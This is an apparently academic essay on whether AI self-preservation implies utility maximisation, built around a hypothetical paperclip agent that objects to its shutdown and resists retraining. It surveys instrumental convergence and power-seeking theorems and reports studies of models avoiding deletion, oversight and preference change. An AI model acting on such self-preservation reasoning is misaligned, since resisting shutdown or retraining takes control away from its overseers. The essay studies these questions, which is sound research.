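# Self-preservation, utility maximisation and the separability of goals and beliefs in language models

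## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. It takes in information, chooses an action, and checks the result before choosing the next one. Many agents run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text. People who build and study agents routinely describe them as having goals and beliefs. These terms come from descriptions of people, and two disputes depend on how far they apply to machines. The first is whether an agent's tendency to preserve itself shows that it maximises a utility function. The second is whether an agent's beliefs stay the same when somebody changes its goals.

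Both questions arise in an imaginary case in which a company tells an agent to make paperclips. The agent orders wire, books machine time and starts production. When an operator prepares to switch it off, the agent sends a message objecting that the order is unfinished. The operator switches it off anyway. The following week the company retrains the agent to make staples, and it does so from then on.

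One question is whether the agent was maximising a utility function when it objected. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Writers use the term "utility maximiser" in more than one sense, and the answer may depend on which sense is meant.

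Does the agent that makes staples still believe the same things about the world? It presumably still believes that steel wire bends and that the supplier delivers on Thursdays. It is harder to be sure about its worldview, meaning its general beliefs about the world, people and itself. The company would no doubt prefer to replace the goal and keep the agent's world model, the part that predicts what happens and what its actions would cause. This assumes that the world model is a distinct part of the agent that can be kept when the goal is replaced.

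### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire moves an agent to make the world match it. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical, but if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list and the shopper corrects the basket (Thompson, 1998, in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* applies the same distinction to other states of mind, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

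Turning the picture into a definition has proved difficult. Michael Smith's proposal, summarised in *A State of Besire* (2021), distinguishes beliefs from desires by how they respond to contrary evidence. If an agent's camera shows an empty box, a belief that the box is full of paperclips tends to disappear, while a desire that it be full tends to persist, so the agent goes back to the machine. Other philosophers define the difference by which ought to change when the two don't match, the state of mind or the world. Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) opposes the whole approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports little sign of a consensus. The encyclopedia entry also records a dispute over whether some states, called "besires", have both directions of fit.

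Direction of fit makes the question about staples seem easy. The facts about wire do not determine what anyone should make from it, so a change of desire seems to leave those facts, and beliefs about them, unchanged. David Hume held that belief and motive are separate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) draws on him to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Whether goals combine as freely with beliefs is a separate question.

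On a widely held account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Because this definition includes belief, behaviour alone may not show whether an agent's desires have changed. An agent that starts making staples may have acquired a new desire, or it may have kept the old one and formed a new belief, for instance that selling staples is the quickest way to pay for more paperclip wire.

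### Final and instrumental goals

AI researchers more often write "goal" than "desire". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. If an agent wants paperclips for their own sake, getting wire to make them is an instrumental goal. A goal can be both final and instrumental. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she does not.

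Staying switched on could be a final goal or an instrumental one. Bostrom notes that humans often seem to place some final value on their own survival. A designer could build an artificial agent that places none on it. Such an agent might still have an instrumental reason to stay on, since it can make paperclips tomorrow only if it is running tomorrow. It would have a similar reason to avoid the retraining, because an agent that wants staples would do little to make paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, including survival.

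Some goals are neither final nor instrumental. Suppose the agent's final goal is to do what the company asks, and this week the company asks for paperclips. Buying wire is a means to making paperclips, but making paperclips is itself doing what the company asks. Philosophers call the agent's desire to make paperclips a realizer desire, a desire for something that would count as one way of fulfilling a desire the agent already has. If the agent wanted paperclips only in this way, the switch to staples may not have changed its final goal.

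### How a language model is made and put to work

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights so that the network does better on some measure. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the two main stages of training a language model.

In the pretraining stage, developers take a very large body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, and break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to estimate

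P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", it should put most of the probability on "be". To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The product of this stage is a base model, which continues almost any document plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

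Much of this text is by or about people, and predicting it well requires some understanding of what they want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of the fact that David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compare the base model to an author and call the characters it can write personas.

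Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on dialogues in which a character called the Assistant gives good replies to a user. They then use human rankings to adjust the weights again, so that helpful and honest replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues argue that this process mostly selects and refines one persona out of the many that the model can already produce, though they do not claim to know how complete that account is. Even without the theory, "persona" is a useful name for the character that a model presents, whether training or a prompt has selected it.

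A company that deploys the finished model usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. This changes what the model does without changing its weights. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or an ordering system and run it in a loop. They may also give it files to serve as memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents with files that record their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language, which the model reads when it decides what to do next. In one well-known set of such agents, each has a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals, and makes a plan for each day.

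In an agent of that design, an engineer can replace the line about paperclips with one about staples and leave the notes on suppliers untouched. A language model's weights contain no such line, so an engineer might instead use fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes numbers on which the model's knowledge of wire may also depend. Researchers would then have to find out how the change affects that knowledge and the agent's wider view of the world.

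### Four things "its goal" can mean

When somebody asks what the paperclip agent's goal was, there are at least four things the word could refer to.

The plainest kind of goal is an instruction in the prompt, such as "make paperclips". Anybody with access can read it and change it in seconds. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) catalogues the goals that a future AI system might have. It groups system prompts with the longer documents in which developers set out how a model should behave, and leaves open whether a model would adopt the goals in these texts as its own.

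The word "goal" could also refer to what the persona values. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to a language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. Similarly, a reader can call the character David ambitious without saying the same of the network that wrote him. An Assistant that values doing what the company asks would make paperclips under one prompt and staples under the next without any change in its values.

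Sometimes people mean the training objective, which is accurate prediction in pretraining and a high score from whoever or whatever rates the replies in post-training. Developers use this objective to adjust the weights, but the finished system doesn't necessarily pursue it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers pretrained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Kokotajlo lists scoring well as one goal a model could acquire in training. His other possibilities include a goal that coincided with high scores during training but doesn't afterwards.

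That leaves whatever in the weights steers the model's behaviour across prompts, and perhaps across personas. It might be quite crude. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a learned pattern of reaching for trash whenever trash is in sight, and contrasts it with a system that competently seeks paperclips over the long run. It might also be a mixture of goals. Kokotajlo distinguishes a model that weighs two goals against each other in every situation from one that pursues one goal in some situations and another in the rest.

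Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether anything in the weights has goals apart from the personas. At one end, the network is an alien agent, usually pictured as a shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction), that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network resembles an operating system or a neutral engine running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. What they call the router view lies in between. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch personas until one holds the user's attention. The whole system then works towards engagement, although no persona has that goal.

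In the paperclip case, all four could differ. The prompt contains an order for paperclips, the persona values following instructions, the training objective was approval from human raters, and the weights might encode a habit of finishing whatever is half done. If the company switched to staples by editing the prompt, it changed only the instruction, whereas fine-tuning could have changed both the persona and the habit.

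### Drives, wants and motivational depth

Writers on self-preservation in AI often speak of a "drive" to survive. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote two early papers on the subject in 2008, used "basic drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". That definition covers behaviour but not its cause. In ordinary speech, a drive is an urge that a person feels and can give in to or resist, and Bostrom thinks the word is misleading for that reason. He points out that nearly everyone with a tax return to file has good instrumental reason to file it, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do so.

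How wanting something differs from tending to do it is an old problem in the philosophy of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman with a stutter, who is disposed to stutter but doesn't desire to. The example counts against the simplest theories, which hold that to desire something is just to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Similarly, the paperclip agent may tend to produce messages like this one when someone mentions switching it off, without wanting anything. The definition of self-preservation that assumes least is behaviour that tends to keep a system, or some part of it, running or unaltered, whatever the cause.

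Even if the agent does want something, the want may be shallow. An observer would learn little from the utility function of an agent whose preferences lasted only as long as the current prompt, and a goal stored in one line of a file is easy to replace without changing anything else. Both questions therefore lead to a third, whether language models have motivations with any depth.

"Motivational depth" has no settled definition, and related terms are not much better defined. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines motivation as the process that initiates, guides and maintains goal-oriented behaviour, but this doesn't cover how deep motivation goes. Marks and colleagues say that agency and goal-directed behaviour lack a well-established definition. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, comes closer to a definition. He considers a system an agent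 if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent set of goals.

Drawing on these ideas, we can provisionally define motivational depth as how far an agent's wants persist across contexts, direct its effort, trade off against one another and explain one another. The paperclip agent's want would persist if the agent still pursued paperclips in a new setting where nobody had mentioned them, just as someone can want new skates for months while thinking about them only occasionally. The want would direct effort if the agent kept working on the order through setbacks that made it abandon other chores. Its wants would trade off if it gave up some paperclips for cheaper wire at a fairly steady rate, however the request was worded. They would explain one another if it wanted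 wire in order to make paperclips, and stopped wanting wire once paperclips no longer required it. An agent could do well on one of these criteria and badly on the rest, so depth in this sense comes in degrees and need not reduce to a single score.

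## What it takes to be a utility maximiser

Whether the paperclip agent counts as a utility maximiser depends on which of three senses of the term we use. The senses are easy to confuse because an ideal planner would satisfy all three.

An agent is a utility maximiser in the representation sense if some utility function fits its choices. The agent need not contain anything resembling that function, just as a planet's path fits an equation that is not represented anywhere in the planet.

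In the steering sense, an agent is a utility maximiser if it brings about the same small set of outcomes from many different starting points. For example, an agent that makes paperclips still ends up with a box of them if somebody moves the wire or the supplier delivers late. An observer may be able to predict the outcome quite well without being able to predict the agent's next step.

In the calculation sense, a utility maximiser internally represents possible outcomes, scores each one, and selects the action with the best expected score. Behaviour can provide evidence of this process, but a researcher has to examine the mechanism to confirm it.

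A thermostat set to 20°C qualifies as a utility maximiser in the representation sense, since its behaviour fits a utility function that is highest when the room is at 20°C. It also steers a little, since the room ends up near 20°C whether it starts at 5°C or 15°C, and opening a window only makes the heater run longer. But if an electrician wires the switch backwards, the thermostat will keep heating a hot room, because it can't find another way to reach 20°C. It isn't a maximiser in the calculation sense, because it only compares one reading with one setting and considers no alternatives.

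The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs broken by tumbles that point it in random new directions. It tumbles less often while the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so it drifts towards food from almost any starting point. The cell steers by comparing the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. It does this without calculation and has no representation of the food it will reach.

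A classic chess engine calculates by generating sequences of moves, scoring the positions they lead to, and playing the move with the best score. It also steers the game, since it can reach checkmate against weaker players from a huge variety of positions. But it scores only chess positions, so it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

Chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot calculates the probability of each possible next token, not the value of an outcome. It may also write out several plans and rate them, which is a kind of calculation, and the network might do something similar without writing it out. How well it steers depends on how a company deploys it. A chatbot that answers one question can't adjust afterwards, whereas the same model running as an agent can try another supplier when an order fails. As for representation, every system's behaviour fits some utility function,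 so the label means little unless we restrict which functions count.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when an agent's preferences fit a utility function. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists the four axioms that the agent's preferences must satisfy:

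- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, then it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for any lottery Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

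Independence means that adding the same chance of something else to both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If the agent prefers steel wire to copper, it also prefers a one-in-ten chance of steel to a one-in-ten chance of copper. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

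the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)],

where E stands for the expected value. To see where the numbers come from, give the best outcome, a full order of paperclips, a utility of 1, and the worst, an empty box, a utility of 0. For half an order, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between half an order for certain and a gamble that yields a full order with probability p and an empty box otherwise. If p is 0.7, half an order has a utility of 0.7. Independence then allows us to replace half an order with that gamble wherever it appears in a larger lottery. Every lottery thus reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers whichever chance is higher. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

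The theorem does not show that any actual agent satisfies the axioms, or that it should. It also does not specify what the agent prefers. An agent that wanted to be switched off as soon as possible could satisfy all four axioms. An agent could also satisfy them without calculating utilities, because the theorem establishes only that a utility function represents the agent's preferences.

### Money pumps

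One reason to expect agents to satisfy the axioms is that breaking them can be expensive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with A. A trader offers C in return for A and a cent, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, and after that A for B and a cent. The agent accepts both and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. A utility function for these preferences would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

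Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) generalises from cases like this. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy does strictly better. One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down hygiene training for nurses that would cost $10,000 and save an expected 100 lives. No single price for a life is consistent with both decisions. If he reversed them, he would expect to save 99 more lives and would spend $990,000 less. Conversely, if nobody can rearrange his budget to save more people, then Robert behaves as if he had set a consistent price, apart from complications that arise when an option costs more than what remains of the budget.

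Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent does as well as it can by its own standards, we can view it as having consistent utilities. He adds that a powerful AI might still make mistakes, since perfect coherence would take too much computation, but that people probably couldn't spot them. He says the argument covers only outward behaviour. Robert may never think of a price for a life, and may find the idea repellent, but if the argument succeeds, he is still a utility maximiser in the representation sense.

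Training could create some of this pressure in practice. Developers reward agents for good results, and an agent that pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started gets worse results. But the pressure applies only to mistakes that worsen results in the situations the agent meets. If nobody offers the three trades in sequence, the circular preference does no harm.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

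Thornley objects that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that a gambler whose probabilities break the rules of probability can face a guaranteed loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they need substantive assumptions about what the agent will do.

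Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they might still prefer neither, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Having to pick one does not remove the gap, because they can pick arbitrarily.

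A trader can try to exploit this by offering the album for the egg and a dollar, then offering the egg alone for the album. Accepting both trades doesn't go against any preference, but it leaves the person with the egg and no dollar. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness without requiring agents to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades and their own later choices. Such agents avoid these money pumps even though no utility function represents their preferences.

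The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. Two agents with the same preferences, each holding the album, might respond differently to the same offer because they have turned down different things. Remembering is not hard for an agent that keeps good records, but a language model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones could still lose the dollar.

*Why not subagents* gives a different reply, that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. We can picture such a system as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose one member wants only paperclips and the other only staples. A trader is equally likely to offer three staples for one paperclip or three paperclips for one staple. Whichever offer comes, the member who would lose by it will veto it. But if the members agree beforehand to accept either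 offer, each can expect a net gain of one item, so both have reason to agree. From then on, the committee trades as if it valued the two goods at a fixed rate. This shows why some agents with incomplete preferences would become more like utility maximisers, provided they foresee the offers and can bind themselves.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Bales, examines the simple version of the argument, on which advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. Bales concludes that the argument fails, although he thinks we can learn from how it fails about how to model such systems. An agent can avoid exploitation without making its preferences more consistent, for example by refusing to deal with strangers.

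### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if the exploitation argument worked, it would be little help in predicting what an advanced AI would do, according to Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any agent maximises utility perfectly if the utility function assigns 1 to the complete history of what the agent actually does and 0 to every other history. Shah's own version assigns U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets 1 at every step and any different policy gets less.

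By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a utility maximiser. So is the agent that lost three cents, since we can give the highest utility to the history in which it makes those trades. This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, and when an observer sees only what an agent does in a world without chance, the axioms require only a transitive ranking of histories. Anybody can write down such a ranking with the actual history at the top. But the resulting utility function only restates the behaviour it is meant to explain, and an observer would have to know everything the agent does before writing it down.

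The obvious remedy is to restrict what the utility function can be about. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does so by assigning utility only to the state of the world at a final time, not to anything that happens on the way. Imagine an agent that always stays in whichever of three connected rooms it starts in. If it were maximising utility and valued ending up in the kitchen more than in the hall, it would walk from the hall to the kitchen. Staying put is therefore the best policy only if all three rooms have the same utility, in which case every other policy is equally good.

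With that restriction, the representation sense is close to the steering sense. The test depends on what the agent would do from each starting point, which can't be learned from a single history, and it is hard to pass only when the agent acts now to influence something later. It also requires no trader. The theorem applies only to a deterministic world where the agent can see its current state, and the proof fails when the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

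Someone still has to show that a given agent cares about distant outcomes. Shah argues only that intelligence alone does not guarantee this, and he treats whether people will build goal-directed agents as a separate question. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him about how much the coherence arguments contribute. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and she thinks the arguments describe a force towards such behaviour. That force could be real but weak in a particular system, so whether an agent cares about distant outcomes has to be settled separately for each system.

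### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to do this for language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Fixing the outcomes in advance ruled out Shah's trivial function, and meant that a model could easily have given answers that no ranking of the 500 would fit.

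Each question presented two outcomes, A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to respond with one letter only. The researchers repeated questions and swapped the order of the options, which gave them the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

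P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted numbers predict choices that the researchers held back, the more the model's answers resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

The fit improved steadily with scale. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if the winner of each pair were picked at random. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models about lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the utility of a lottery to equal the expected utility of its outcomes, and larger models came closer to this. They did so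 even when they had to infer the probabilities, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028.

Some of the tests went beyond representation. In 20 small scenarios with two starting states and two final ones, larger models tended to value a starting state according to where it was likely to lead. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. They also trained simple statistical readouts, called linear probes, to predict the fitted utilities from a network's internal activity, and the predictions were better for larger models. This is some evidence for the calculation sense, although a probe can detect information that the network never uses to make a choice. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60%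 of the time. Even when a model ranks an outcome highly, it need not work any harder to bring it about.

The content of the utilities attracted as much attention as their structure. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices and calculated that it would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, although the researchers caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

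One result casts some doubt on the claim of coherence. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. People who discount this way tend to choose the larger, later sum while both dates are far away, then switch to the smaller one when it is nearly due. The experiment only compared immediate payments with later ones, so it did not show whether GPT-4o would make that switch.

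A more basic criticism is that forced choice builds in completeness. A model that may answer only A or B cannot report that the two outcomes are incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but Thornley's example of the egg and the album shows that an agent can choose between outcomes it finds incomparable. A model that always answered A would appear indifferent once the researchers averaged over both orders. Gaps in a model's preferences might still leave a trace in the data. If a model almost always preferred x with a small bonus to x alone, but split evenly between y and either version of x, the fitted utilities would predict its choices badly. Searching directly for such triples would test completeness better than measuring decisiveness.

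Coherent answers may not express a model's own preferences, since a model that imitated a sensible person well would also answer coherently. Mazeika and colleagues regard coherence as evidence that the models have values and are not just parroting opinions, but coherence alone cannot distinguish the two. They also found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause.

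### Trade-offs and changes of wording

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models on a game in which earning the most points could mean giving something up. Each model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with instructions to maximise its points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, with a severity from 0 to 10. The penalties were a period of shutdown, a chance that the model's weights would be deleted, human oversight, restricted capabilities and reduced computing power. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran each of the 48 combinations of model and version 50 times at every level of severity.

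A model with a stable aversion to shutdown should take the three points while the penalty is mild and give them up once it becomes severe enough. Of the 48 combinations, 23 showed a statistically significant effect of severity on choices, but only five (10.4%) met the researchers' standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities was a gradual trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points as soon as there was any chance of deletion, but the severity of a shutdown made no difference to its choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the points only when the chance of deletion reached 50%.

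The 54.2% figure supports only limited conclusions. In 14 of those 26 combinations, the model's pattern of choices did not change as severity rose from 0 to 10. A model that takes three points every time is consistent, and its behaviour fits a utility function that counts only points, which is what the model was instructed to pursue. The top two categories in the classification also required choices to move in one direction at every step, so a small deviation could disqualify a large effect. Sonnet 4.5's response to restricted capabilities ranged from always taking the points to never taking them, but was still classified as weak. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. They also could not carry out most of the penalties, and a model might have treated the whole game as fiction.

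Their follow-up experiment is more informative about what a utility function would have to contain. A model might avoid deletion only because a deleted model earns no more points, so the researchers repeated the game and told the models it was the final round. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which fits that explanation, but the follow-up also used fewer samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, giving up the points at a severity of about 3.8, compared with 7.3 before, even though oversight posed no threat to its score. A utility function that counted only points over the whole game would fit GPT-5's change but not the other two models' results.

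*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' preferences stay the same when the wording changes. It used different tasks from *Utility Engineering* and concentrated on fairly small models that anyone can download, so it was not a replication. In one task, the model divided a sum of money between itself and another party. Most models split it nearly evenly, and their choices fitted a standard utility function with a penalty for inequality. When the same decision was presented as a currency exchange, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves. Switching from the first person to the third also changed the results.

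A defender of coherent preferences could reasonably answer that sharing a windfall and exchanging currency are different situations, and that people treat them differently too. But then the utility function depends on how the situation is described as well as on who gets how much money. If every change of wording counts as a new outcome, the function again just records whatever the model happened to do, which was Shah's complaint. Cook and colleagues use utility functions only to summarise behaviour, and state that language models do not actually want anything.

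They also tested a task with several steps, in which the model received job offers one at a time and decided whether to accept or keep looking. They inferred from its decisions how patient it appeared to be. These choices were harder to explain with a consistent set of preferences than the choices in the money-sharing task, and the preferences they did recover were more fragile. An agent that has to fill a paperclip order over several days faces decisions much more like the job search than like a single choice between A and B.

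## Whether a drive to survive implies a utility function

In the best-known arguments about AI and survival, the premise is that an agent pursues a goal and the conclusion is that it will try to stay on. An onlooker who sees the paperclip agent object to a shutdown may reason in the opposite direction and conclude that it is maximising something. Whether the objection does imply a utility function depends partly on how much the best-known arguments assume.

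### From a goal to survival

The argument from goals to survival goes back to Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot takes whatever actions it expects to serve that goal, including changes to itself. A better search algorithm would help in every later game, so the robot has reason to improve its own software. But a careless change could alter its goal, with effects that last just as long, so it also has reason to study how it works and state its goal precisely before it changes anything. If it also cares about checkers, it needs some way to weigh the two games, and a utility function provides one.

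Omohundro then argues that the robot would remove inconsistencies from its preferences. He takes the expected utility theorem to show that any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility can be exploited, which Thornley disputes. Business rivals and natural selection create pressure to fix only the mistakes that somebody is already exploiting, but a system that can inspect itself could also look for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet and fix the easy ones. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

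Such a robot would protect its utility function, because it would play less chess if somebody changed that function to value checkers instead. It would also protect itself, because it can't play chess while switched off.

The conclusion about survival depends on little of the earlier reasoning. To have a reason to survive, an agent needs a goal and some foresight, but its preferences need not be complete or even consistent. Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and staples but cannot rank one against the other, so no utility function represents its preferences. It can make neither while it is off, which is reason enough to stay on.

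Bostrom states the conditions more explicitly. The agent's final goal must extend some way into the future, and the agent must be able to do more for that goal by surviving. He considers preserving goals more fundamental than survival, at least for software that can copy itself. If the company shuts down one copy of the paperclip agent while another copy fills the order, this does little harm to the goal. Omohundro thinks that copies would still usually protect themselves, since each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

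An agent sometimes has reason to change even its goals. Bostrom's examples include an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Omohundro adds that a defeated military system would rather accept a partial change of goals than be destroyed. A utility maximiser may therefore accept retraining or shutdown, or even seek shutdown. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that have a shutdown button and meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause its pressing, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

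### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modelled the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

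Suppose the paperclip agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it permanently in a state called "off", or stay on. If it stays on, it can move permanently to one of three other states: making paperclips, making staples or sitting idle. If it cares only about its average reward over the long run, it will choose the end state with the highest reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in a quarter of draws.

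The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Four different numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest number in six of them, whatever the numbers are. The theorems rely on symmetries of this kind, in which the options open to an agent after one action contain a copy of the options open to it after another.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could earn from a state if it acted optimally. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). Power is therefore 1/2 in the "off" state, where only one reward is available, and 3/4 if the agent stays on and can choose among three.

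The one-in-four result depends on several assumptions. The agent has to act optimally, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. The agent also has to be patient, because if it cared only about its next state, it would compare "off" with "on", and shutdown would be best half the time. The number of end states matters too. If the agent could choose among three ways of shutting down, each leaving the factory in a different condition, the odds would again be even. Finally, the rewards have to be drawn symmetrically. A developer who gave a reward of 1 for "off" and 0 for everything else would make shutdown optimal every time.

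### When survival is worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help Gallow with most of his projects, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, staying switched on might help the paperclip agent, but fighting the operator could be slow or risky.

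Some people reply that such things would cost a superintelligent agent little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the agent's costs will be low has already assumed something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out. He also gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery.

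Gallow tests the convergence claim by treating an agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asking which choices they would make rational. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, so they are no more likely than not to favour survival. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards acts that give the agent more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

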